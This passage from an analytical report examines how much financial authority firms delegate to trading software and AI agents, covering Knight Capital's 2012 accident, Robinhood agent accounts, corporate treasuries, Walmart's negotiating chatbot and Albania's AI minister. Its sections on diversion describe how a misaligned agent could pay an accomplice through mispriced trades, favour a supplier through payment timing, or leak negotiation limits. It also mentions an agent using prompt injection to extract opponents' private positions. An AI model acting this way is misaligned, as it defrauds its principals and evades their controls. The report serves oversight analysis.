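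### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had asked it to trade, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

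The program at fault was SMARS, an execution system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If reactivated, Power Peg would keep sending orders without checking whether the customer's order was complete.

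In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or yes/no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

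When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS, so SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had net holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own.

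Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system could not match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes. At that average pace, it would have passed $2 million in about a second.

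Staff tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight could legally have disconnected SMARS at any moment, but it had no procedure for deciding when staff should do so. Disconnecting it would also have left Knight holding billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Trading authority is therefore harder to revoke cleanly than a spending budget, because a principal who takes back control of a trading account also takes back whatever the software has bought and can sell it only at the current price.

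In October 2011, ten months earlier, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate automated price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. This was the kind of medium-sized failure that Christiano thought people might never see. Knight fixed the system involved but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### The market access rule

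A US regulation designed to prevent this kind of accident was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they are trading their own money or giving customers access. They must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is outside set bounds, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker must run the controls itself, so that a customer cannot loosen them.

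Suppose a broker sets a customer's limit at $5 million. The customer's program holds $3 million of shares, has unfilled orders for another $1.9 million, and sends a new order for $200,000. Filling every order would bring the total to $5.1 million, so the broker's system rejects the new one. A check that counted only completed trades would have let the order through. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits with this defect, and the firm had no overall capital limit that could block orders automatically.

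Brokers must also review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they did. But the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The rule therefore did not prevent the loss, though controls that actually met it would probably have made the loss much smaller.

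Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3 per cent of what the accident cost, so a broker's fear of losing its own capital is probably a stronger incentive than the fine. In the EU, national authorities had diverged in how they supervised algorithmic trading, including pre-trade controls and testing, so the markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a briefing on the subject in February 2026.

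Pre-trade limits do little against steering, since a program that made slightly bad trades every day could stay within them indefinitely.

### AI agents with brokerage accounts

On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. An agent can access only the money the customer deposits there. At launch it could trade shares but not options, futures or cryptocurrency, which the company said would follow. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one button. Robinhood says agents will show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate", but may also place orders without the customer's input on each one.

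In its disclosures, the company warns that automated strategies may move quickly and be hard to stop in real time, and that customers could lose their entire investment. It also says that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents. If something looks wrong, its support staff can review the customer's request and the agent's actions, but the customer is responsible for making sure the agent behaves as intended.

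*Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments* (Kirui, 2026) mentions another platform, Liquid, that lets people trade from inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, had flagged autonomous agents as needing new forms of supervision only months before Robinhood launched its agent accounts.

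Professional investors appear more cautious, at least with language models. Some systematic firms already use machine learning in trading and in choosing portfolios. But in June 2026 the FSB found little evidence that anyone was using generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Firms were exploring AI agents that would scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution. Some large banks and brokers had given traders AI research assistants, for example to compare ways of hedging a position.

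The FSB's draft warned that AI agents might take unauthorised, irreversible actions, and that firms could not practicably watch every decision in real time as use grew. It also warned that firms relying on the same models might all trade in the same direction, which could worsen a crisis. This could happen without any agent breaking a limit. If 100,000 households use copies of one model and a news report leads it to sell, each household may make a small, permitted trade that adds to a crash. In August, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction and that frontier AI posed risks.

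In its final guidance, released in October, the FSB tells firms to set clear risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The FSB also removed an earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that AI agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The guidance is not binding, and it addresses financial institutions rather than households that connect their own agents to brokerage accounts and have no compliance department to apply it.

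### The five questions applied to trading

The amount delegated on paper can be very different from the amount delegated in practice, as it was with Knight's unenforced limit. Robinhood's separate accounts are a stronger control, because an agent buying ordinary shares cannot spend more than the customer has deposited. Robinhood did not say in its announcement how much money it expects customers to put in these accounts.

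Many of the automation figures describe execution, where a person or another system has already chosen the investment. Systematic funds delegate the choice of investment to software, and household agents can now make that choice too. The software is permitted to trade only certain kinds of asset, but it may have wide discretion over what to buy within that range.

A principal can revoke a program's access in seconds if somebody knows which program to stop, but selling what the program has bought may take much longer. A firm that has replaced its dealers with software may also have nobody left to trade by hand.

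Trading records are unusually good. Brokers and exchanges both keep them, and the SEC was able to reconstruct Knight's 45 minutes of faulty trading in detail. But Knight's own staff could not interpret the records fast enough to help. When an AI agent trades for a household, the broker can see the orders, but the AI company may hold the record of the reasoning behind them. Neither company has a clear duty to judge whether the trades served the customer.

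### Whether the money can leave the market

Most trading programs would be of little use to a misaligned AI, because they have narrow objectives and can only spend money on trades. Knight's SMARS program could buy and sell shares, but it could not rent computers, pay an accomplice or hire anyone. The $460 million Knight lost went to whoever was on the other side of its trades or bought its unwanted positions. Trading is therefore good evidence that firms delegate when it is profitable and that their rivals follow, but weak evidence that an AI could use delegated money for its own ends.

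A trade can still move money to a chosen recipient if the price is bad enough. Suppose a thinly traded share is worth $10, an accomplice offers it at $10.40, and an AI agent buys 1,000 of them. The accomplice gains $400 at the customer's expense, and the purchase looks like a poor investment. The same trade in 1.5 million shares would transfer $600,000. Price checks and market surveillance make a trade that large risky, and the scheme is much harder in heavily traded shares, where other sellers would offer a better price.

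Unlike an execution algorithm, a language-model agent could understand a scheme that involves an accomplice. Such an agent can do many things besides trade, so the account's permissions are what restrict it to trading. Those permissions may widen. Robinhood launched trading accounts and a credit card for AI agents on the same day, so a customer can let one agent both invest and shop, with a separate limit on each. It would be a larger change if Robinhood let agents transfer cryptocurrency as well as trade it, because an agent could then send money to a wallet that the customer does not control.

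## AI agents in corporate treasuries

A company's treasury manages its cash. Its staff keep enough in each bank account for the day's payments, pay suppliers, hedge against exchange-rate swings, and invest any surplus. Because a treasury sends money to outsiders every working day, an AI agent with authority to release its payments could pay an accomplice, which Knight's trading software could not do. Few companies appear to have granted that authority so far.

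### One payment from invoice to settlement

Suppose a German supplier sends an American manufacturer an invoice for €400,000, due in 60 days.

1. The accounts-payable team reads the invoice and compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record. An AI agent can do this and flag anything that looks wrong.
2. The treasury adds the payment to its cash forecast. An agent can forecast whether the right account will hold enough on the due date.
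3. The manufacturer earns dollars but owes euros, so a rise in the euro from $1.10 to $1.15 would add $20,000 to the bill. An agent can recommend a hedge, such as agreeing today on a price for euros to be delivered in 60 days.
4. Somebody prepares the payment instruction, which contains the supplier's bank details, the amount, the date and the account to debit. An agent can prepare it.
5. Somebody with authority over the account releases the payment. An agent could do this too, if the company allowed it.
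6. The banks settle the payment, and the company matches its bank statement to the invoice. This matching, called reconciliation, is also work an agent can do.

Requiring a person to release payments offers less protection than it seems to. If an agent put an accomplice's account number into the payment instruction, the approver would still see the right supplier and the right amount. In a 2026 essay, J.P. Morgan imagines a treasurer who approves a hedge in nine seconds after reading the system's two-sentence summary, which is too little time to check much. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the treasurer has formal authority over the decision, but most of the real authority has passed to the system. J.P. Morgan warns in the same essay that staff who face too many alerts may start "rubber-stamping" them.

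### Levels of authority

*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) sorts AI systems into five levels. Aldasoro is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Desai works at the Bank of Canada.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Sends simple alerts and answers balance queries | Make every decision |
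| Assistant | Recommends actions | Carry them out |
| Operator | Carries out workflows defined in advance | Write the rules |
| Actor | Changes payment priorities or strategy as conditions change | Set risk limits |
| Agent | Runs the whole process | Exercise minimal oversight |

Siemens is an example of the operator level. According to Global Finance's *How Autonomous Treasury Speeds Cash Visibility*, the company adopted J.P. Morgan's programmable payments in late 2023. When a local account falls below a set threshold, the system moves money into it from a central pool, so Siemens can keep local balances near zero. Nobody approves each transfer, but fixed rules determine where the money goes, so the system would be of almost no use to a misaligned AI.

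Kyriba, which sells treasury software, offers agents built on Anthropic's Claude model that work mostly as assistants. One of its executives told Global Finance that they can summarise, explain and flag anomalies, but anything that could affect payments still requires approval. The finance chief of Genpact, a business services company, told Fortune (2025) that it uses its own accounts-payable agents in-house, with "autonomous data capture" and more processing that no person touches. He did not say whether the agents, which Genpact also sells, can release a payment.

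The software vendor HighRadius aims to automate over 90 per cent of the work of finance departments by 2027, and its chief executive suggests that the company will not survive if it misses this target. This percentage is a poor measure of control over money, because the remaining work could include all the large payments. In October 2026 the financial technology company FIS launched an agent product for collections, liquidity, risk and cash flow, according to *FIS Wants to Help CFOs Forecast Cash Flow With Agentic AI* (2026) in the payments trade publication PYMNTS.

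Some products on offer would reach the actor level. PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash — Carefully* describes systems that forecast a company's cash needs, move excess cash into money market funds or overnight deposits, and bring it back when payroll is due. The article names several sellers of these systems but no company that uses one in its treasury. At the top of the scale, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent might negotiate payment terms, but J.P. Morgan says nobody has implemented this yet.

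### What treasurers and finance chiefs report

In early 2026, Crisil Coalition Greenwich published a survey of more than 100 treasurers in the US, Europe and Asia, at companies with turnover above $500 million. Fewer than 10 per cent of their teams used AI for core functions such as financial forecasting and fraud detection, and half had not started using AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Corporate Treasuries Are Slow to Adopt AI, Survey Finds* (2026).

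The second set covers 142 large companies and suggests more enthusiasm for AI, largely because it includes plans. Almost half expected to use AI for cash-flow forecasting within 12 months, and a third for fraud prevention, according to Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Companies Overhauling Treasury Departments with AI and Other Digital Tools* (2026). Reconciliation was the most popular use. *Tech in corporate treasury* (Miarka, 2026) reports that more than half of the companies already used AI for it or planned to within a year. Companies can use AI for all three tasks without giving it authority to release payments.

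Reported use of AI agents in particular is much lower. PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that 5 per cent of finance teams "use agentic AI for cash flow management", down from 6 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the share using generative AI for this purpose rose from 16 to 80 per cent.

The 5 per cent appears to come from PYMNTS Intelligence's *Time to Cash*, an October 2026 survey of 100 finance chiefs at US companies, carried out with J.P. Morgan. If so, it represents five companies. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be from about 2 to 11 per cent. The fall from 6 per cent in the 2025 edition, which had a sample of 375, is therefore well within sampling error. The wording is also broad enough that a company could answer yes if its agent only updated forecasts or chased customers for late payments, so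 the share that lets an agent send money may be smaller.

The two research groups report different levels of AI use. PYMNTS Intelligence found that 94 per cent of companies use at least one AI tool for cash flow, while half of the treasurers Crisil surveyed had not begun using AI. The PYMNTS survey is several months newer and covers only US companies. A finance chief might also count a chatbot that summarises a spreadsheet, which a treasurer might not consider treasury AI. But both groups' results suggest that few companies have delegated much authority over cash, so if delegation is profitable and competitors copy it, that copying has barely begun in corporate treasuries.

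### A language model as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai tested whether a language model could manage a bank's cash in a high-value payment system. Banks use these systems, such as Fedwire in the US, to settle large payments one at a time with money that the central bank advances against collateral. Tying up collateral is expensive, so cash managers try to fund outgoing payments with incoming ones, but if they hold too little cash, payments are delayed.

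The researchers described three scenarios to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, and asked what it would do. They gave it no special training and no rules for any particular payment system. They ran each scenario ten times, in a new session each time.

In the first scenario, the bank has $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. The model delayed both small payments in all ten runs. It did the same when the researchers replaced "urgent" with words such as "important", or scaled the sums up to billions. When they varied the probability of the urgent payment, the model delayed both small payments in every run at probabilities from 50 down to 0.5 per cent, in nine of ten runs at 0.25 per cent, and in seven of ten at 0.1 per cent.

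Aldasoro and Desai interpret this as a consistent precautionary motive, but it might equally show that the model's choices depended little on the odds. At a probability of 0.5 per cent, waiting is worthwhile only if delaying the urgent payment would cost at least 200 times as much as delaying the two small ones. The prompt did not give these costs, so it is hard to tell whether the model's caution was justified.

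In the second scenario, the bank has $10 and owes payments of $1 and $2. There is a 90 per cent chance that it will receive $2 in the first period and a 50 per cent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next. The model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment in nine of ten runs, and delayed both in the other. The researchers acknowledge that this was not fully optimal. Sending only the $1 payment leaves $11 if the incoming money arrives and $9 if it does not, while sending only the $2 payment leaves $10 or $8. Either way, the bank can cover the urgent payment only if the money arrives, so it could have sent the $2 payment with the same chance of falling short.

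The third scenario asks how much liquidity to obtain at the start, at a cost of 1.5 per cent:

- In the first period, the bank owes $5, with a 1 per cent cost of delay, and has a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5.
- In the second, there is a 90 per cent chance that it must make an urgent $10 payment, with a 1.5 per cent cost of delay, and again a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5.
- In the third, it must pay anything still outstanding, and borrow at a higher rate if it is short.

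The model chose $5 in eight runs and more in the other two. Five dollars is a sensible choice, but the model underestimated the risk of having to borrow. It put the risk at about 0.045 per cent, on the assumption that both incoming payments would have to fail. The bank actually falls short if the urgent payment arises and either incoming payment fails, which has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8 per cent, 40 times the model's figure. This mistake could matter with other numbers, but it did not here, because obtaining another $5 would have cost 7.5 cents to avoid an expected loss of about half a cent (if emergency borrowing cost 3 per cent).

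Finally, the researchers had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online multiple-choice form about similar situations. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sends between $1 million and $5 million. The agent completed the form without help and tended to ask for human intervention in the suspicious cases. But the answer options included verifying or flagging the instruction, which made caution easy. No real money was at stake in any of the experiments.

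Aldasoro and Desai conclude that a general-purpose model can make simple cash-management choices and that banks could adopt purpose-built systems "with a human in the loop". In a later policy brief, they recommend starting with low-risk work such as queues of non-urgent payments, with audit logs and fallback procedures. They are more cautious still in the abstract of the journal version, writing that such models "may assist" with routine decisions and could help lay the groundwork for specialised systems that automate "bounded tasks". The experiments test a model's competence and its caution towards other people's suspicious payments, so a misaligned model could pass them all.

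### Reasons to widen authority

The most direct incentive is to earn more on idle cash. Suppose a group of companies keeps a $200 million cushion spread across its accounts and could earn 4 per cent on that money elsewhere. The cushion costs the group $8 million a year in lost returns. If a system that moves cash continuously reduced the cushion to $50 million, the group would gain $6 million a year. PYMNTS says that large groups may hold hundreds of accounts in different currencies and countries, too many for staff to manage by hand.

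Jiko's *2026 Corporate Cash Confidence Survey* also notes that payments increasingly take place outside banking hours. According to Miarka, all banks in the euro area must now be able to send and receive instant payments. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. Some of the pressure comes from senior management, since Citi Institute's *AI in Treasury* finds that chief executives increasingly treat AI as a company-wide priority.

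A company can get much of this gain by giving an agent fairly safe kinds of authority. Transfers among the company's own accounts and a few approved funds do not give money to anyone else, and the bank can block every other destination. Supplier payments are riskier because the list of recipients keeps changing.

### Reasons to hold back

Treasurers are holding back mainly for mundane reasons. In Crisil's first survey, the biggest obstacle was a lack of expertise, followed by the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems. Financial data are often messy too. About 40 per cent of the 142 companies in the second survey ran their treasuries on several poorly connected business systems, and around a fifth still relied on spreadsheets and manual work. These obstacles may shrink because, according to Miarka, SAP and Oracle are building AI into software that treasuries already use.

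Finance chiefs also worry about control. PYMNTS (2025) found that they welcome AI as an assistant but not as a substitute for executive judgment in irreversible or externally facing decisions. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to e-mail, purchasing, accounting and payments can combine under one identity powers that financial controls have kept separate for decades. PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reports that Germany's central bank has warned that treasury agents could show herd behavior, as the FSB feared in trading.

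It is hard to tell whether technical obstacles or other reasons do more to limit the use of agents. The rapid spread of generative AI suggests that technical obstacles are not the whole explanation. But a chatbot can work from a pasted spreadsheet, while an agent needs live access to banks and ledgers, so poor systems would limit agents more than chatbots.

Some companies may also gain little from letting an agent release payments. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Make Cross-Border Payments Faster* (2026) points out that preparing an international payment can take much longer than sending it. A company could automate the preparation and still have a person release the payment without losing much time.

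### The five questions applied to treasuries

The published surveys count companies rather than dollars, so the amount of money delegated to agents is unknown. It could be large. A company that pays its suppliers $2 billion a year sends about $8 million each working day, and an agent with unlimited authority to release payments could commit the company's whole balance in a morning. For now, companies seem to delegate mostly forecasts, matching and recommendations, along with transfers under fixed rules.

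A supplier payment has an unusually narrow purpose because the invoice specifies the recipient and the amount. This makes diversion easy to define, but an agent can still steer benefits to a supplier through the timing of payments. If it pays a $5 million invoice 30 days early, it in effect gives the supplier an interest-free loan, which is worth about $25,000 at a 6 per cent annual rate. An agent that always paid one supplier early and the others on the due date would break no rule unless the company had written one about timing. An agent could also favour one bank when placing deposits.

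A company can quickly cancel an agent's access, but it may not recover money the agent has already sent. An instant payment reaches the recipient within seconds, and the company then needs the recipient's cooperation or a court's help to get it back. Taking the work back from the agent could also become harder over time, since staff may lose skills they no longer use, as Aldasoro and Desai warn.

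Treasury records are good evidence of where money went. Banks produce their own statements, which the agent cannot alter, and auditors can compare them with the company's ledger. The statements do not record why the agent chose a particular bank or payment date.

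## Purchasing by AI at Walmart and in Albania's public tenders

A treasury pays for things that another department has already decided to buy. Those earlier decisions determine who receives the money, so an AI system that makes them can direct spending without any access to a bank account. A retailer that wants new shopping carts, for example, has six decisions to make:

1. Need: whether to buy carts, and how many.
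2. Specification: what size, material and durability to ask for.
3. Supplier: which company to buy from.
4. Price and terms, including delivery and payment dates.
5. Acceptance: whether the carts that arrive match the order.
6. Payment.

AI systems now settle prices and terms for some purchases at Walmart and a few other large companies. For other purchasing decisions, they mostly advise or prepare documents. Albania has appointed an AI minister for public tenders, but the government has so far delegated far less to AI than it has announced.

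A misaligned AI would gain most from choosing the supplier, but writing the specification could be almost as useful. If the carts must have a wheel that only one company makes, that requirement decides the supplier before anyone bids. Control over price is less useful, since it changes only how much an already chosen supplier receives.

### How Walmart's negotiating system bargains

Walmart has a huge number of small suppliers whose contracts are worth too little to justify a human negotiator's time. It used to offer them standard terms without negotiating, but it now uses a chatbot from Pactum, a company founded in 2019, to bargain with some of them.

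*This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how a customer sets up Pactum's system. With help from Pactum's negotiation experts, the customer's staff answer questions about the price, delivery, payment dates and guarantees they want. They also say which of these they would trade for others, and what limits they will not go beyond. The chatbot then asks the supplier questions to learn its preferences, and looks for the deal that is worth most to the customer while leaving the supplier reasonably satisfied.

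Suppose Walmart pays a supplier $100,000 a year, 60 days after each invoice. The supplier is short of cash and borrows at 20 per cent, while Walmart's cost of capital is 6 per cent. The chatbot offers to pay after 15 days in return for a 2 per cent discount. Walmart saves $2,000 and loses about $725 by paying 45 days earlier. The supplier gives up $2,000 but saves about $2,400 in interest. Both gain from a deal they would not have found by negotiating over price alone.

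*AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from ASCM, a trade association for supply-chain managers, gives the results of a pilot in Canada. The pilot covered goods and services that Walmart uses rather than sells, such as carts and fleet services. Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20 per cent of participating suppliers and did so with 64 per cent, in 11 days on average. It saved 1.5 per cent and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. More than 80 per cent of suppliers found the AI system straightforward, though ASCM notes that rigid terms may be unfair to them, and a small company may feel that it cannot refuse Walmart.

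The savings are modest and justify the cost only if the contract is large enough. In 2021 one Pactum plan cost $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. At a saving of 1.5 per cent, a $600 fee pays for itself in the first year on contracts above $40,000, and a $6,500 fee on contracts above about $433,000. These figures exclude the annual licence and the benefit of paying later. Because the licence is spread over all the contracts, the case for delegating is good for a company with thousands of them but poor for one with fifty.

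Walmart's limits leave the system little room to act for its own benefit. According to ASCM, the company programs it with precise limits on what it may concede. Pactum's *Capture savings*, a sales page, promises that anything outside a customer's limits goes to the customer's staff and that the system records every offer and counteroffer. In the pilot, the chatbot bargained only with companies that already supplied Walmart, so it could not send money to a new recipient. It could still have favoured some suppliers over others. If the limits allowed a price rise of up to 2 per cent, granting one supplier the full rise would be worth $2,000 a year on a $100,000 contract.

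Walmart could also easily revoke the system's authority. Nobody at the company negotiated most of these contracts before it introduced the chatbot, so if Walmart switched the chatbot off, the suppliers could go back to standard terms.

### How far automated negotiation has spread

Walmart extended the pilot to the United States, Chile and South Africa, where the chatbot reached deals with 68 per cent of suppliers and saved 3 per cent on average. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported in 2023 that the chatbot had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once, and that about three-quarters of suppliers preferred it to a person. Walmart was then still using it to negotiate purchases of equipment rather than of the goods on its shelves.

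Two years later the system's scope was wider. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart uses AI to negotiate, without human approval, replenishment terms for low-margin items it buys often. This fits the premise that principals widen a system's authority after it performs well. But Walmart appears to have widened that authority carefully, by adding routine products for which a bad deal would cost little and would soon come up for renewal.

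Other companies keep more control. Revilla and Saenz report that a person approves the final agreement at Maersk, the shipping company, and they class Vodafone's system as semi-autonomous. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) groups both companies with Walmart as running AI negotiators at scale with binding terms. That description is compatible with human approval at Maersk, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the software there closes deals alone.

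Most figures for the wider market come from Pactum, which sells the purchasing agents. Pactum (2025) says that more than 50 large enterprises use its agents, that the largest deal was worth $140.5 million, and that the agents negotiated and signed the fastest deal in 87 seconds. It does not say whether a person approved the largest deal. It also reports a 489 per cent increase in the spending its agents handle but gives no starting figure, so the total cannot be calculated. Walton College's *Bridging the AI Gap*, which describes research by Remko van Hoek at the University of Arkansas, finds a surprising gap between the hype about AI in purchasing and its actual use.

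Pactum's software is also moving into other purchasing decisions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it can invite several suppliers to bid for a new contract, which brings it close to choosing among them. It also checks purchase requests against company policy, according to a company description on Gartner, a site where businesses compare software. A system that combined these functions could influence whether a company buys something, who gets to bid and how much the winner is paid.

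Limits on price, unlike limits on payments, work only while the other side does not know them. PYMNTS describes MIT research that staged more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the high-performing agents tricked its opponents into revealing their private positions through prompt injection, slipping instructions into text that another AI system reads. If a supplier learned that a buyer's agent could concede 4 per cent, it would hold out for 4 per cent, and the agent would lose money without breaking a rule. A misaligned agent could cause the same loss by revealing the figure.

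### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's website. The law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) says Diella's main task would be to oversee public tenders by assessing each submission independently. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. On this description, Albania was about to let an AI system choose the state's suppliers.

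Rama later described a smaller role for Diella. In a speech marking the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, published by the Albanian Government, he said that the competent commission would continue to make the final decision, "based on all the information provided by Diella". He said that every step would be auditable and that anyone who wished could review the process by hand. He also said that Albania was at an advanced stage of moving the entire process to AI.

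There was little outside evidence for that. In February 2026 Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, described Diella as technically still a chatbot. An IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told her that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. (The court case in the title concerns an actor who says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent.)

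The government's own statements suggest that it had not yet built the system. In *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, the Media and Information Agency's transcript of a 2026 press conference, Rama says that experts have drafted 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank has raised no objection to them, and that Albania is now ready to start building. Under the plan, Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registries, draft specifications, calculate budget ceilings, and review and evaluate bids.

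In November 2026 Rama again said that Albania was ready to begin work on the system, according to Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, which adds that humans will still make the decisions. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella. The economy minister's target for bringing AI into public procurement is autumn next year, apparently meaning 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

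Fourteen months after Rama's announcement in September 2025, Albania had apparently still not delegated any purchasing to AI, though a list of governments that had done so might well have included it. Rama had reasons to announce early, since Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and is under pressure to show progress against corruption. Companies that sell or use AI have similar reasons to describe plans as if they were already in operation.

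### Who would control Diella

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). AKSHI also runs the state's databases and IT systems. In December 2025 anti-corruption investigators acted against what they allege was a criminal network at the top of the agency. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports measures against eight people, including AKSHI's director general and deputy director.

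IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises the allegations from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged AKSHI's director and deputy director and the owners of two technology companies, but none of the accused had been indicted. Later that month Tirana Times (2026) reported the arrest of a businessman whom prosecutors call a central figure in the group.

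The contracts for developing Diella are not among the suspect tenders, and none of these reports alleges that anyone tampered with it. The case is still a problem for Rama's argument because, although nobody can bribe a language model with a box of cash, someone can bribe the people who decide which records it reads, what instructions it follows when comparing bids, and when to replace it with a new version. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a local account of a New York Times story, raises the question of whether an AI minister's builders could program it to ignore certain evidence of corruption.

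The commission would have formal authority over each award, but whoever configured the system could have much of the real authority over all of them. A corrupt engineer could distort every tender in the country with one change to the instructions, while a corrupt member of an evaluation panel can distort only the tenders their panel reviews. The companies that supply the underlying model would also have some influence, probably without wanting it, because a new version might weigh the same two bids differently.

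Rama has since split AKSHI and created a state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions, which is recruiting specialists for the project. The company may be better suited to the work, but a small group of engineers would still control the system. Rama's promise that anyone can check a result by hand is more useful. Losing bidders have a strong motive to check, an advantage public tenders have over Walmart's private negotiations. Checking helps only if they can appeal safely, and the alleged kidnapping suggests that some could not.

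### American tests and plans

In 2026 a US group, the ATARC Agentic AI Lab, tested three AI agents on a vendor's mock $8.5 million proposal to modernise a fictitious agency's data. One agent checked the proposal against federal purchasing regulations, another checked it against executive orders, and the third assessed its technical content. The agents found gaps in the small-business subcontracting documents, the security framework details and the cost justification. They also identified strengths, such as the proposal's fit with executive orders on AI. Human reviewers kept authority over all final determinations and award decisions.

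The lab's co-chairs, one of whom leads data and AI sales to governments at Amazon Web Services, describe the test in Nextgov's *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement*. That title is too strong for an experiment on one invented proposal. The co-chairs give no figures for missed problems or false alarms. They acknowledge that the system needs confidence scores, so that reviewers know when to trust a finding, and that it cannot yet allow for an agency's own exceptions to the rules. The test shows that agents can produce a plausible compliance review, but not how often a contracting officer could safely rely on one.

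Federal plans are much larger than this test. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing office, asked companies how AI could automate buying decisions for common goods and services. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA's To-Do List by December* (2025) puts such purchases at close to $500 billion a year, about two-thirds of federal contract spending, and the number of users at up to 250,000. The $500 billion is the value of the purchases the tools might assist with, and the agency's request for ideas did not give AI authority over any of that spending.

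One of the plan's measures of success is that each contracting officer should manage more contracts. Suppose an officer works 1,800 hours a year and has 60 contracts, or 30 hours for each. With 180 contracts, she would have 10 hours for each. Her legal powers would be the same, but she would have a third of the time on each contract to disagree with the software.

NASA is beginning to use AI for market research and for developing requirements, before any supplier bids, according to an official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*. Recent staff cuts have made this help more important. NASA's procurement office manages spending equal to 85 per cent of the agency's budget, so even a modest influence on requirements could affect a lot of spending.

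### What people still decide

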